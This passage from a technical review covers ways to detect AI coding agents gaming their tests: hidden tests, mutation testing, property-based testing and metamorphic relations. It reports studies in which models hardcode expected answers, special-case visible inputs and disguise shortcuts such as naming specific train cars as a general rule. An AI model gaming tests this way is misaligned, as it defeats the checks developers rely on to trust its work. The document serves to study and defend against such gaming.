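| Model does not see the tests | 12.2% | 83.5% | 23.0% | 89.4% |

Hiding the tests made much less difference when the model had three attempts. When a program failed one of the original tests, feedback showed the model the failing input, the program's output and the expected output. Feedback also showed when a program had passed both the original tests and the larger suite, so that the model could try a different bug. But most of the model's early failures were on the original tests.

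Developers often give agents the same kind of information. An agent that can't open the test files may still be able to run the tests and read the error messages, which usually include the expected answer. On short problems with a handful of tests, a few of these messages can reveal almost as much as the files. A developer who wants to keep tests held out has to withhold the error messages too. Reporting only the overall pass rate would reveal less, though an agent could still learn something from it over many attempts.

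These percentages show what a model can do on request, not how often it would do so unasked, because each model was given a correct solution and told to break it. Without such instructions, showing a model the tests may not be enough for it to get past them. In the 2024 comparison of mutation methods by Wang, Chen and colleagues, adding the existing tests to the prompt made the results slightly worse. Kiele and colleagues suspect that their prompt worked better because it told the model to get past the tests.

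The ability also varies between models. GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded on only 31.7% of the HumanEval problems when it could see the tests, and 5.5% when it could not. More capable models did better, so a small visible suite probably offers less protection as models improve. The test suites of projects with hundreds of tests across many files should be harder to evade, but Kiele and colleagues did not try any.

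### Tests that agents add to their patches

Agents often add tests to their patches, and these could also help strengthen a test suite. Goel and colleagues used mutants to measure how good these tests are. They chose 271 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one successful patch for each, and planted 1,962 rule-based mutants in the code the agents had changed. The tests the agents had added or edited killed 68.1% of the mutants, compared with 45.6% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

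The agents' tests also killed 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the benchmark's tests missed. Goel and colleagues conclude that tests written by agents can help strengthen benchmarks.

Tests written by agents can probably supply good candidates, but somebody would have to check them first. The mutants were altered copies of the agent's own program, so a test could kill one by requiring whatever that program happens to do. Of the patches that included tests, 52% had all their tests written after the agent's last necessary change to the code, and only about 9% came with a record of a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards, which would show that the test detects the reported bug. Running each test on the developers' fix would remove some unsuitable tests, but it would also discard tests that conflict with the fix only on a point the task leaves open.

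Another of the study's results suggests that the risk is greatest in code that the benchmark's tests don't need in order to pass. Goel and colleagues undid each block of an agent's changes in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they called the block unneeded. In needed code, 4.6% of all mutants were killed by the agents' tests but by neither the benchmark's tests nor the original tests. In unneeded code, the share was 9.3%. The agents' tests thus added proportionally more in unneeded code, where it is also least clear what the task required.

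Undoing an agent's patch one block at a time is a coarse kind of mutation, and doing the same to developers' fixes gives some idea of how common survivors are in honest code. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch could each be undone without making the benchmark's tests fail, compared with about 14% in a developer's fix. A survivor in an agent's program is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

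### Pairing hidden tests with mutants

All these ways of strengthening a benchmark depend on a reference solution. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) works from a written specification instead. It also produces something different, a prompt that tells an agent how to do a job such as customer service, together with descriptions of the agent's tools.

One model writes tests from the specification, and the system splits them into visible and hidden tests. A second model revises the prompt until the resulting agent passes the visible tests. The second model can't open or change the hidden tests, which the system stores separately and runs only at the end.

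A third model then makes mutants of the finished prompt. It works from a list of five to seven realistic failures for each specification, such as carrying out a request without checking the customer's identity. A separate check confirms that each altered prompt produces the bad behaviour, which removes mutants that change only the wording. The system runs the visible tests on the remaining mutants and counts how many they catch.

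Hidden tests show whether the prompt works in situations that the second model did not see, while mutants show whether the visible tests would detect certain known failures. Rehan tried the method on four specifications, and then on a revised version of each with new requirements. The average mutation scores for the original specifications ranged from 86% to 100%, and the finished agents passed 97% of the hidden tests.

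In all seven successful runs on the revised specifications, the agents passed every visible test and those tests caught every mutant, but the agents passed an average of only 78% of the hidden tests. The customer-service agent averaged 62.5% on the hidden tests. The visible tests detected every failure on a short list, but the second model still wrote prompts that passed those tests without following the whole specification.

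## Property-based testing: checking general statements on generated inputs

Each of Rehan's hidden tests checked one situation that a model had thought of in advance. In property-based testing, the tester writes a general statement and a tool generates inputs to check it.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages now have similar libraries. The best known for Python is Hypothesis.

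Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe a property-based test as a way to check a statement of this form by sampling:

for every input x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program and P is the property, which relates the program's output to its input. The tester also writes a generator, which should draw only valid inputs, because a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm. The library then draws an input from the generator, calls the program and checks the property. Hypothesis does this 100 times by default.

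When the property fails, the library shrinks the input by trying smaller versions, such as a shorter list or lower numbers, and keeping those that still fail. A random input that exposes a bug is often long and messy, and shrinking leaves a short one that a person can follow by hand.

### Complete properties, partial properties and reference programs

Suppose a program should sort a list. "The output is in order" is a partial property, since every correct output satisfies it but so do some wrong ones. GenProg's empty list would pass, and so would a sorting function that loses some of the repeated elements, an example from *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the test also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, the property is complete, meaning that only the right answer can pass.

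Partial properties are often the only ones a tester can write down. A tester can't predict which numbers a random number generator should produce, but for some distributions none should be negative. Testing this property exposed a bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Another common partial property is a round trip, in which one operation should undo another. If a function splits a dictionary into chunks, joining the chunks should give back the original.

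A tester who has a reference program can require the program under test to give the same output. This is as strict as a complete property if the reference is correct and each input has only one right answer. Otherwise the test may reject correct programs. The reference can be slow or limited to small inputs. In an example in *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model had written a fast but faulty algorithm. Comparing it with a direct simulation on small inputs revealed a mismatch, and the model switched to a different algorithm.

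A tester can also compare several runs of the same program, which is the idea behind metamorphic testing.

### A property test for `merge`

Two properties are enough for `merge`. Property 1 is that the output is sorted and disjoint, so each interval ends before the next one starts. Property 2 is that the output covers a number exactly when the input covers it. In Hypothesis, the test could look like this:

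```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def covers(intervals, x):
    return any(start <= x <= end for start, end in intervals)

endpoint = st.integers(0, 20)
interval = st.tuples(endpoint, endpoint).map(sorted)

@given(st.lists(interval, max_size=6))
def test_merge(intervals):
    output = merge([list(pair) for pair in intervals])

    # Property 1: sorted and disjoint
    assert all(start <= end for start, end in output)
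    assert all(a[1] < b[0] for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))

    # Property 2: covers the same numbers as the input
    for pair in intervals + output:
        for x in pair:
            assert covers(output, x) == covers(intervals, x)
            assert covers(output, x + 0.5) == covers(intervals, x + 0.5)
```

The generator draws up to six intervals with endpoints between 0 and 20 and puts each pair of endpoints in order, so that every interval is valid. The test gives `merge` a copy of the list in case the program alters its input. The test does not specify the right answer for any particular list.

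Program H passes. Programs G and S fail on many inputs, though not always for the same reason:

| Input | G | S |
|---|---|---|
| `[[1,10],[2,3]]` | fails Property 1 | fails Property 2 |
| `[[4,5],[1,2]]` | fails Property 1 | fails both |
| `[[1,2],[2,3]]` | fails Property 1 | passes |
| `[[1,2],[7,9]]` | passes | passes |

Neither property is enough alone. G returns most lists unchanged, and an unchanged list covers the same numbers, so G always satisfies Property 2. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy Property 1. Together, the properties allow only one answer for each input if the output's endpoints are whole numbers, which a stricter test would also check.

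Property 2 must be checked at half-integers as well as whole numbers. Given `[[1,2],[3,4]]`, a program might return `[[1,4]]` because it treats 2 and 3 as adjacent. Both lists cover the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and no others, so a test that tried only whole numbers would accept the wrong answer. Checking 2.5 reveals the error because only the output covers it. It is enough to check each endpoint and the point half a unit above it, because coverage can change only at an endpoint and different endpoints are at least one unit apart.

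A tester could easily leave out the half-integers, since the endpoints are all whole numbers. A tester who misread the task in the same way as the program's author probably would leave them out.

Suppose S first fails on `[[8,14],[3,19],[5,6],[0,2],[17,20]]`. Hypothesis might drop the last three intervals, find that S still fails, and then lower the numbers until it reaches `[[0,1],[0,0]]`. S returns `[[0,0]]` for this list and loses everything above 0, which points to the missing maximum.

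### How many inputs it takes

The earlier calculation for held-out tests also works for generated inputs. If a share *p* of them triggers a fault, the chance that at least one of *N* independent inputs does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Each additional held-out test needs its own expected answer, but here a larger *N* costs only computing time.

| Inputs that trigger the fault | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 3,000 |
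|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

If a fraction *p* of generated inputs trigger a fault, a tester needs about 3/*p* inputs for a 95% chance of finding it. If a program passes on 3,000 generated inputs, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from that generator. The program could still fail on every input that the generator never produces.

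Stored answers usually fail almost at once on generated inputs. In a random list of two intervals with four different endpoints, the intervals are equally likely to be separate, partly overlapping or nested, and they are in order half of the time. Apart from the one overlapping pair in its table, G is right only when the intervals are separate and in order, so it fails on about five lists in six. S is right only when they are in order and not nested, so it fails on two in three and has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten such lists. Making G's table longer would hardly help, because there are about 150 trillion lists of six intervals with endpoints from 0 to 20. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) uses a program much like G as the extreme case of what ordinary tests accept.

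A stored answer inside an otherwise correct program is much harder to find. Suppose a faulty visible test requires `[[1,3],[2,6]]` to give `[[1,5]]`, and an agent adds a line to H that returns this answer for that input alone. Even if every generated list had two intervals, only about one in 50,000 would trigger the line. Running the property on the visible tests' inputs as well would expose the stored answer, which violates Property 2 because the input covers 6 and the output does not.

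If the program treats a small group of inputs specially, testing slightly altered versions of the visible inputs may reveal this, as in the audits that *TestJack* describes. Testers can check whether a property holds for an altered input without working out the correct answer. Some libraries also search the program itself for unusual inputs. In a talk, the software-testing company Antithesis (2026) lists searching the code for constants among the strategies for generating test data. This could help catch a line that misclassifies the number 7, since the 7 appears in the code.

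### Faults under rare conditions

Random inputs also rarely trigger faults that need several conditions at once. In *SpecBench*, SQL databases often failed when a query combined features that worked separately. Suppose a fault needs three features together, and a generator includes each one independently in one query out of ten. Only one query in 1,000 then has all three, and 100 queries find the fault about 10% of the time. Changing the generator helps far more here than running it for longer. If it included each feature in half of its queries, one query in eight would have all three, and 100 queries would almost certainly find the fault.

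A generator can also build the rare inputs directly. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, a system that marks students' programs by comparing them with a reference solution on generated inputs. One possible exercise is to recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions. A random string of ten lower-case letters is a palindrome about once in 12 million draws, so a program that always answered "no" would pass nearly every time. A teacher can instead have the generator make a random string and append its reverse. Questioner also tests the inputs on mutants, and it produces an autograder only if the inputs identify the mutants correctly. Anyone with a reference solution could also use mutants to check a generator of test inputs for agents' code.

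Jing and colleagues measured how well models write such generators. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that the libraries' own tests missed and that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. The agents could read the code but had to judge what was correct from the documentation. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed without it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models when told to write property-based tests, finding 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When given an open-ended request for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, largely because it tended to stop after exposing one bug. A developer who wants a program checked against its whole specification should therefore ask for that explicitly.

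Jing and colleagues also examined samples of bugs that the property tests missed. In 31% of these failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them. In both cases *p* was zero, so generating more inputs would not have helped. With the open-ended prompt, where the agents wrote ordinary examples, the most common failure (59%) was a wrong expected answer. Property tests thus spare agents some of the difficulty of working out answers but require them to choose suitable inputs.

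### Properties as feedback for a model

He et al. used properties to help models correct their own code. One model writes a program from a problem statement and its visible tests. A second, which can be a copy of the first, proposes five properties and 64 inputs per round. The system discards any property that contradicts a visible test, then runs the program on the inputs. If a property fails, the first model receives the shortest failing input, the wrong output and the property, and tries again, up to five times. The final program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

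On LiveCodeBench, this raised the share of problems solved from 64.4% to 76.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B and from 63.1% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The best competing method reached 72.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 65.5% to 70.2%.

Properties account for only part of the improvement. He and colleagues added the components one at a time for DeepSeek-R1-32B on LiveCodeBench:

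| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% |
| Show the model the shortest failing input | 67.2% |
| Add properties | 68.5% |
| Discard properties that contradict a visible test | 71.6% |
| Allow repeated attempts | 76.5% |

Adding properties gained 1.3 points and filtering them gained another 3.1, which suggests that many of the unfiltered properties were wrong. But filtering assumes that the visible tests are correct. A test that required `[[1,3],[2,6]]` to give `[[1,5]]` would make the system discard Property 2, even though that property is correct.

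He and colleagues also measured the effect of inserting the property checks into DeepSeek-R1-32B's programs, before any repair. The share of programs that gave a wrong answer without any error fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, and nearly all of the difference became explicit property failures. The share that passed stayed at 64.4%, so the checks exposed about half of the silently wrong programs, apparently without rejecting correct ones. The errors appear to be mostly ordinary mistakes, but the study did not look for gaming.

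Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is one reason to expect properties to catch a model's own mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63 of 100 LiveCodeBench problems but wrote a property that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones for 87. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 and wrote a working property for 26.

### Property tests and example tests

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with example tests on 16 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail the larger EvalPlus suite because of edge cases or slow running. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each problem. Each kind exposed a fault in 11 of the 16 solutions (68.75%), and together they exposed faults in 13 (81.25%), since each kind caught two that the other missed.

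The tie is weak evidence about which kind is better in general because there were so few problems. Tanaka and colleagues also removed tests that contradicted the task before counting, so the figures don't show how often either kind would reject a correct program. The comparison still gives some reason to use both. Example tests are good at checking special cases that the model can think of but a random generator seldom produces.

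Property tests may add little to a project that already has many example tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* ran both kinds on four modules of one project. Of 366 mutants, the property tests killed only three that the existing examples had missed. But per test, they killed 6 to 33 times as many mutants as the examples did, so a few properties caught much of what a large suite caught. This efficiency may matter more when an agent writes a new program, because the program starts with few tests.

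Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, found that 76% of the mutants that property tests detected were detected within the first 20 inputs. The detection formula predicts this for faults that many inputs trigger. If one input in ten triggers the fault (*p* = 0.1), 20 inputs will detect it 88% of the time. But the 76% figure excludes mutants that the tests never detected, which would include any that depend on rare conditions.

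### Finding bugs in existing software

Early models were poor at writing property tests. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) asked models to write them from the documentation of 40 Python functions, and the best model captured at most 21% of the documented properties. Agents can do more because they can also read the code, run their tests and revise them.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent looked for properties claimed in the code or its documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests for them, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 reports sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both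 valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with the top score in a later ranking, 18 were valid. The researchers sent five reports to maintainers, who merged three fixes, including the one for negative random numbers in NumPy.

In another report, the agent tested a property that was reasonable but wrong. It expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday, but for some years the function did not. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can also give dates in the older Julian calendar.

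Naziri and colleagues extended the work to ten large programs: two deep-learning libraries, two databases, two compilers, two pieces of system software and two engines that run language models. They used the same agent design with Claude Opus 5. The only addition was a short piece of code, for some of the programs, that started them and returned their output. To test cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules in the manual and compared the program with it. For a job due every second day from Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

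The researchers filed 180 reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and the other 68 were awaiting a response. Of the 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes, hangs or similar errors, and 156 were wrong results. A tool that feeds a program random data and waits for a crash would miss the wrong results.

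The low number of rejections depends on careful filtering. A model discarded false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Separately, they checked 30 raw test failures from the same agent design and judged only nine genuine. A developer who automatically rejected every agent-written program that failed a model-written property could therefore reject many correct ones.

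### How much is known about test gaming

Gamed tests could be easier to expose than bugs in established software. Established software is mostly right, so its remaining bugs tend to need unusual inputs, whereas a program that returns stored answers fails on almost every input outside its table. But the properties to test could be harder to find. Established software usually has a manual, and Naziri and colleagues found the property stated in documentation for 78% of the tests they studied, and in code for another 14%. An agent that has just written a program may have written its documentation too, so the properties need to come from the user's request, which may be short.

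The closest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, in which Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran model-written property tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 that had already passed a benchmark's unit tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property test. On the extended version of MBPP, between 3.6% and 7.4% of programs that had also passed the held-out tests still failed a property test.

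These percentages do not measure gaming, or even the share of faulty programs, since a property can be wrong. A manual check found that 26% of the property failures exposed bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions. A program with the same bug as the reference solution would pass any test whose answers came from that solution. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) also found faults in code by the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama that were not visible in ordinary pass rates. But neither result separates deliberate special-casing from mistakes.

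No published study seems to have measured how many programs already identified as gamed property tests would expose. Gabor and colleagues had suitable programs, but they compared held-out tests, model judges and checks for edited test files. The case for using property tests against stored answers therefore rests on the arithmetic, which is strong when the generator covers the whole range of valid inputs. The case is much weaker for heuristics. To catch the three heuristic programs that *EvilGenie*'s held-out tests missed, a property test's generator would have to produce inputs on which the programs' rules fail.

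## Metamorphic testing: checking how outputs change with inputs

The property test for `merge` works because two short statements are enough to decide whether an output is right. For many programs, nobody can write such statements, or checking them would take too long. If a program finds the shortest route through a large road network, a tester can easily check that every road on the route exists, but not that the route is the shortest. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the program at least twice, on related inputs, and comparing the results.

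### Building new tests from old ones

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They noticed that testers usually do nothing more with a test once the program passes it. They suggested assuming that the program still has a bug and using the passed test's input and output to build new tests that might reveal it.

One example is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. A faulty version skips an element whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place, but the faulty version finds neither.

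To test a program that finds the shortest route, the tester can swap the start and the destination. If every road runs both ways, the distance must stay the same, even if the tester doesn't know what it is. A program that updates its distances wrongly will probably give a different distance in each direction.

Another example is a faulty program that solves systems of linear equations. It gives the right solution to a system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into the equations doesn't reveal the fault. But when the tester swaps the second and third equations, which should make no difference, the program reports that there is no solution.

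Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, set out the general procedure. The tester picks a source input *x* and changes it in a stated way to get a follow-up input *x*′. The program *f* runs on both. The tester then checks a metamorphic relation, which is a rule of this form:

if *x*′ is the changed version of *x*, then *R*(*x*, *x*′, *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) must hold

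A relation can also involve more than two inputs. Every correct program satisfies a valid relation, so a violation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one. If the relation holds, all the outputs may still be wrong.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a stored answer is useful for only one input, whereas one relation can check any number of them. A property can also check many inputs, and a tester can check either a property or a relation with a library such as Hypothesis. But a property usually applies to a single output, while a relation compares several runs. Some rules fit both descriptions, such as the rule that decrypting an encrypted message should give back the original. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a metamorphic relation, and property-based tests use similar round trips.

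### Four relations for `merge`

Any correct version of `merge` satisfies these four relations:

- **Reorder:** listing the intervals in a different order does not change the output.
- **Shift:** adding a number *k* to every endpoint of the input adds *k* to every endpoint of the output.
- **Repeat:** listing an interval twice in a row does not change the output.
- **Merge twice:** running `merge` on its own output does not change it.

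This function checks all four from one source input. It reverses the list, shifts it by 1 and repeats the last interval:

```python
def shift(intervals, k):
    return [[start + k, end + k] for start, end in intervals]

def check_relations(merge, source):
    output = merge(source)
    assert merge(source[::-1]) == output                # reorder
    assert merge(shift(source, 1)) == shift(output, 1)  # shift
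    assert merge(source + source[-1:]) == output        # repeat
    assert merge(output) == output                      # merge twice
```

The function contains no expected answers. Program H satisfies every relation. The results for the overfitted programs G and S depend on the source input. Here, `[[1,3],[2,6]]` comes from the first visible test and `[[1,10],[2,3]]` is an input the agent has not seen:

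| Relation | G from `[[1,3],[2,6]]` | G from `[[1,10],[2,3]]` | S from `[[1,3],[2,6]]` | S from `[[1,10],[2,3]]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Shift | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Repeat | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Merge twice | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Reordering the intervals exposes S because S does not sort them. It turns `[[1,10],[2,3]]` into `[[1,3]]` and `[[2,3],[1,10]]` into `[[2,10]]`. Because these outputs differ, the tester learns that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer to both is `[[1,10]]`.

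Shifting cannot expose S, whatever the source input, but a different relation does. S only compares endpoints and copies them to the output. Adding the same number to every endpoint doesn't change any of the comparisons, so S makes the same mistakes on the shifted list.

Merging twice exposes neither program on any input, but it would expose a program that stopped after joining one pair of intervals. That program would turn `[[1,3],[2,6],[5,9]]` into `[[1,6],[5,9]]`, and a second run would turn that into `[[1,9]]`.

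Repeating an interval also catches the mutant that the six tests in the mutation example missed. That mutant compares each interval with the first merged interval instead of the most recent one, so if the tester starts from the second visible test and repeats `[4,5]`, the mutant returns `[[1,2],[4,5],[4,5]]`.

### Why relations need a known answer too

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies all four relations on every input. Reordering or repeating intervals doesn't change its output, shifting an empty list leaves it empty, and merging twice gives an empty list again. One known answer is enough to reject this program, since the first visible test requires `[[1,6]]`. Relations therefore work best alongside ordinary tests.

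Even with all three visible tests, the four relations can miss a faulty program. Suppose a program treats 2 and 3 as adjacent and turns `[[1,2],[3,4]]` into `[[1,4]]`, but otherwise behaves like H. It passes the visible tests and satisfies all four relations. It fails a fifth relation, which requires that multiplying every endpoint by 10 also multiplies the output by 10. Given the program's first answer, the relation requires `[[10,40]]` for `[[10,20],[30,40]]`, but the program keeps the two intervals separate.

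### Starting from the visible tests

The shift relation exposes G only when the source or follow-up input is in G's table and returning that input unchanged would be wrong. On the first visible test, G returns its stored answer, `[[1,6]]`. The shifted list, `[[2,4],[3,7]]`, is not in the table, so G returns it unchanged instead of giving `[[2,7]]`. When the source input is `[[1,10],[2,3]]`, G returns both lists unchanged, and the two wrong answers differ by exactly 1, as the relation requires. A tester who shifted thousands of random lists would probably never see G fail.

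Visible test inputs are good source inputs for catching stored answers, because an agent can only store answers for inputs it knows about. A small change to one of those inputs usually produces one that has no stored answer.

Starting from visible test inputs also helps catch the stored answer that random generation hardly ever finds, the extra line in H that returns `[[1,5]]` for `[[1,3],[2,6]]`. Reversing that input makes H return `[[1,6]]`, which reveals the contradiction on the first attempt. Random inputs are still useful for finding faults unrelated to the visible tests.

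### Renaming objects in logic puzzles

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a metamorphic relation in much this way, but on logic puzzles instead of coding tasks. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A computer can run the rule like a small program.

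The usual checker runs the model's rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the right labels. A model can pass by listing the trains that go east by name, the same trick as G's table. The researchers changed the names of all the trains and cars, kept colours and other attributes the same, and ran the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after this change, but a list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

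Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and more than 80 at the highest. Most shortcuts were on the harder puzzles, and some were disguised. In one, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule about a train's cars, but the rule named particular cars. A person skimming the answer might miss this, but renaming exposes it as easily as it exposes an open list.

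GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which they believe these models did not have. But two of the three Olmo models they tested had such training and also took no shortcuts, so this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

An experiment gives better evidence that the checker matters. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the usual checker and the other with the renamed check. With the usual checker, the model's scores on the two checks diverged after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that training against a relation can remove the reward for a known shortcut. The model may still have had other shortcuts, because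 one that passed both checks would leave no gap.

No published study seems to have tested metamorphic relations directly on coding agents that game their tests. The puzzles support the idea that a relation can expose stored answers, but they offer no evidence about heuristics, which may handle a renamed or shifted input the same way as the original.

### Relations in program repair

Automated repair tools need to know which tests a program fails. In *A metamorphic testing approach for supporting program repair*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues combine repair with metamorphic testing so that a tool can work without a test oracle for individual outputs. *Input Test Suites for Program Repair* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later study, uses violated metamorphic relations to choose the inputs that guide a repair. In experiments with GenProg, Angelix and CETI, the resulting suites complemented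 suites chosen at random or by code coverage.

In both cases, the relations help a tool while it looks for a repair. There seems to be little published evidence on how many overfitted patches relations would catch if they were used to check finished patches. Using relations alone to guide a repair is also risky, because a tool that deletes code, as GenProg often did, could satisfy all four relations by making `merge` return an empty list.

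Relations can also test the repair tool itself. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes nine ways to rewrite faulty code before giving it to a language model for repair. The researchers based them on how people wrote solutions to the same programming-contest problems. These rewrites can show whether a model's success depends on superficial features of the code, but not whether a particular patch is right.

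### Comparing programs written from paraphrased prompts

In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, Wang and Zhu (2024) tried to avoid finding a new relation for every program. They applied a single relation to the model that writes the code: two prompts with the same meaning should produce programs that behave the same.

Their method asks GPT-4 to paraphrase a task description several times and to write a program from each version. A tool generates up to 20 inputs for the program written from the original description. The method flags this program as wrong if more than half of the others disagree with it on at least one input. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, where 24 of GPT-4's programs were wrong, the results depended on the number of prompts:

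| Prompts | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 11.4% |

With five prompts, the method flagged 30 programs, of which 18 were wrong and 12 were correct. It accepted the other 134, of which 128 were correct. Keeping only the accepted programs would raise the share of correct programs from 85% to about 96%, but would discard 12 correct ones. Going from five prompts to seven added false rejections without catching more wrong programs.

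These results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and cover only short problems. The method can also miss test gaming. Wang and Zhu paraphrase only the description and keep the prompt's examples, because changing an example could change the task. If a model wrote five versions of G from the same examples, all five would return unfamiliar lists unchanged and agree with one another. Programs would also agree if the model misread every paraphrase in the same way. Relations such as reordering do not depend on programs making different mistakes.

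*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) applies metamorphic relations before any code is written. The system rewrites a task description in several ways, such as by paraphrasing it or breaking it into steps, and discards rewrites whose meaning appears to have changed. A model then writes code from the rest. In one example, the task required a set of strings, but the model returned a list. A rewrite made the requirement clearer, and the resulting program passed. Across three benchmarks and four models, accuracy improved by up to 17%. This shows that rewriting a task can help a model understand it, but not that it makes gaming less likely.

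The same system also makes new tests from existing ones, sometimes by reordering a list. One task is to find the next palindromic number after each number in a list and add up the palindromes. The system made 15 tests from four and raised code coverage from about 85% to 97%. But in one reordered test, the model wrongly changed two terms of the expected sum from 131 to 161, even though reordering the numbers doesn't affect the sum. The system catches such mistakes by running new tests on a reference solution, which a user asking for new code doesn't have.

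### Where relations come from and how often they are wrong

Developers rarely write metamorphic tests. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 1% of tests contained a metamorphic relation, and those tests came from 20% of the projects examined. *Can Metamorphic Relations be Automatically Discovered?* describes a way to find such tests automatically by looking for ones that run a program at least twice and compare the outputs. *GenMorph* (2023) instead generates relations by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the better ones.

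Language models can propose relations for any program, but the relations may be wrong. For `merge`, a model might suggest that removing an interval from the input never increases the number of intervals in the output. This is false, although it sounds reasonable and holds on all three visible tests. H turns `[[1,3],[2,5],[4,6]]` into `[[1,6]]`, but without `[2,5]` the output has two intervals. A developer who relied on this relation would reject a correct program.

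Xu and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs in Java code. Their tool pairs the method under test with related methods in the same class, such as one that encrypts text and one that decrypts it. It then prompts a model for a relation between them and a test that checks it. The researchers tried four models on 100 methods that already passed human-written tests, and assumed that these methods were correct. Among tests that ran and contained a relation, 5.5% to 14.2% failed, depending on the model. When the researchers simply asked the models for metamorphic tests, 10.8% to 20.7% failed.

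A test can pass even if its relation is wrong, so two people also read one generated test for each of the 100 methods. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 3. Some of the incorrect tests had bugs in their code, and others used relations that did not hold for unusual inputs.

An 8% error rate matters more when a developer uses several relations. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five relations was wrong would be about 34% (1 − 0.92⁵). A wrong relation will not always fail on a correct program, but anyone who automatically rejects code that violates any of the five can expect some false rejections.

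To remove bad relations, the tool runs each one on additional inputs, both in the original program and in mutants of it. A valid relation should hold at least as often in the original as in the mutants, so the tool discards tests that do worse on the original. With the best model, this reduced the share of false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5%.

But this filter relies on the original program being mostly right. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues ran the tool on 50 real bugs that human-written metamorphic tests had originally revealed. It found 22 of them, compared with 7 when the same model received only a plain request. It found 24 without the filter, which had removed some tests that revealed bugs. The problem could be worse with a program like G, which is wrong on most inputs. A good relation would often fail on G, so those failures are no reason to discard it.

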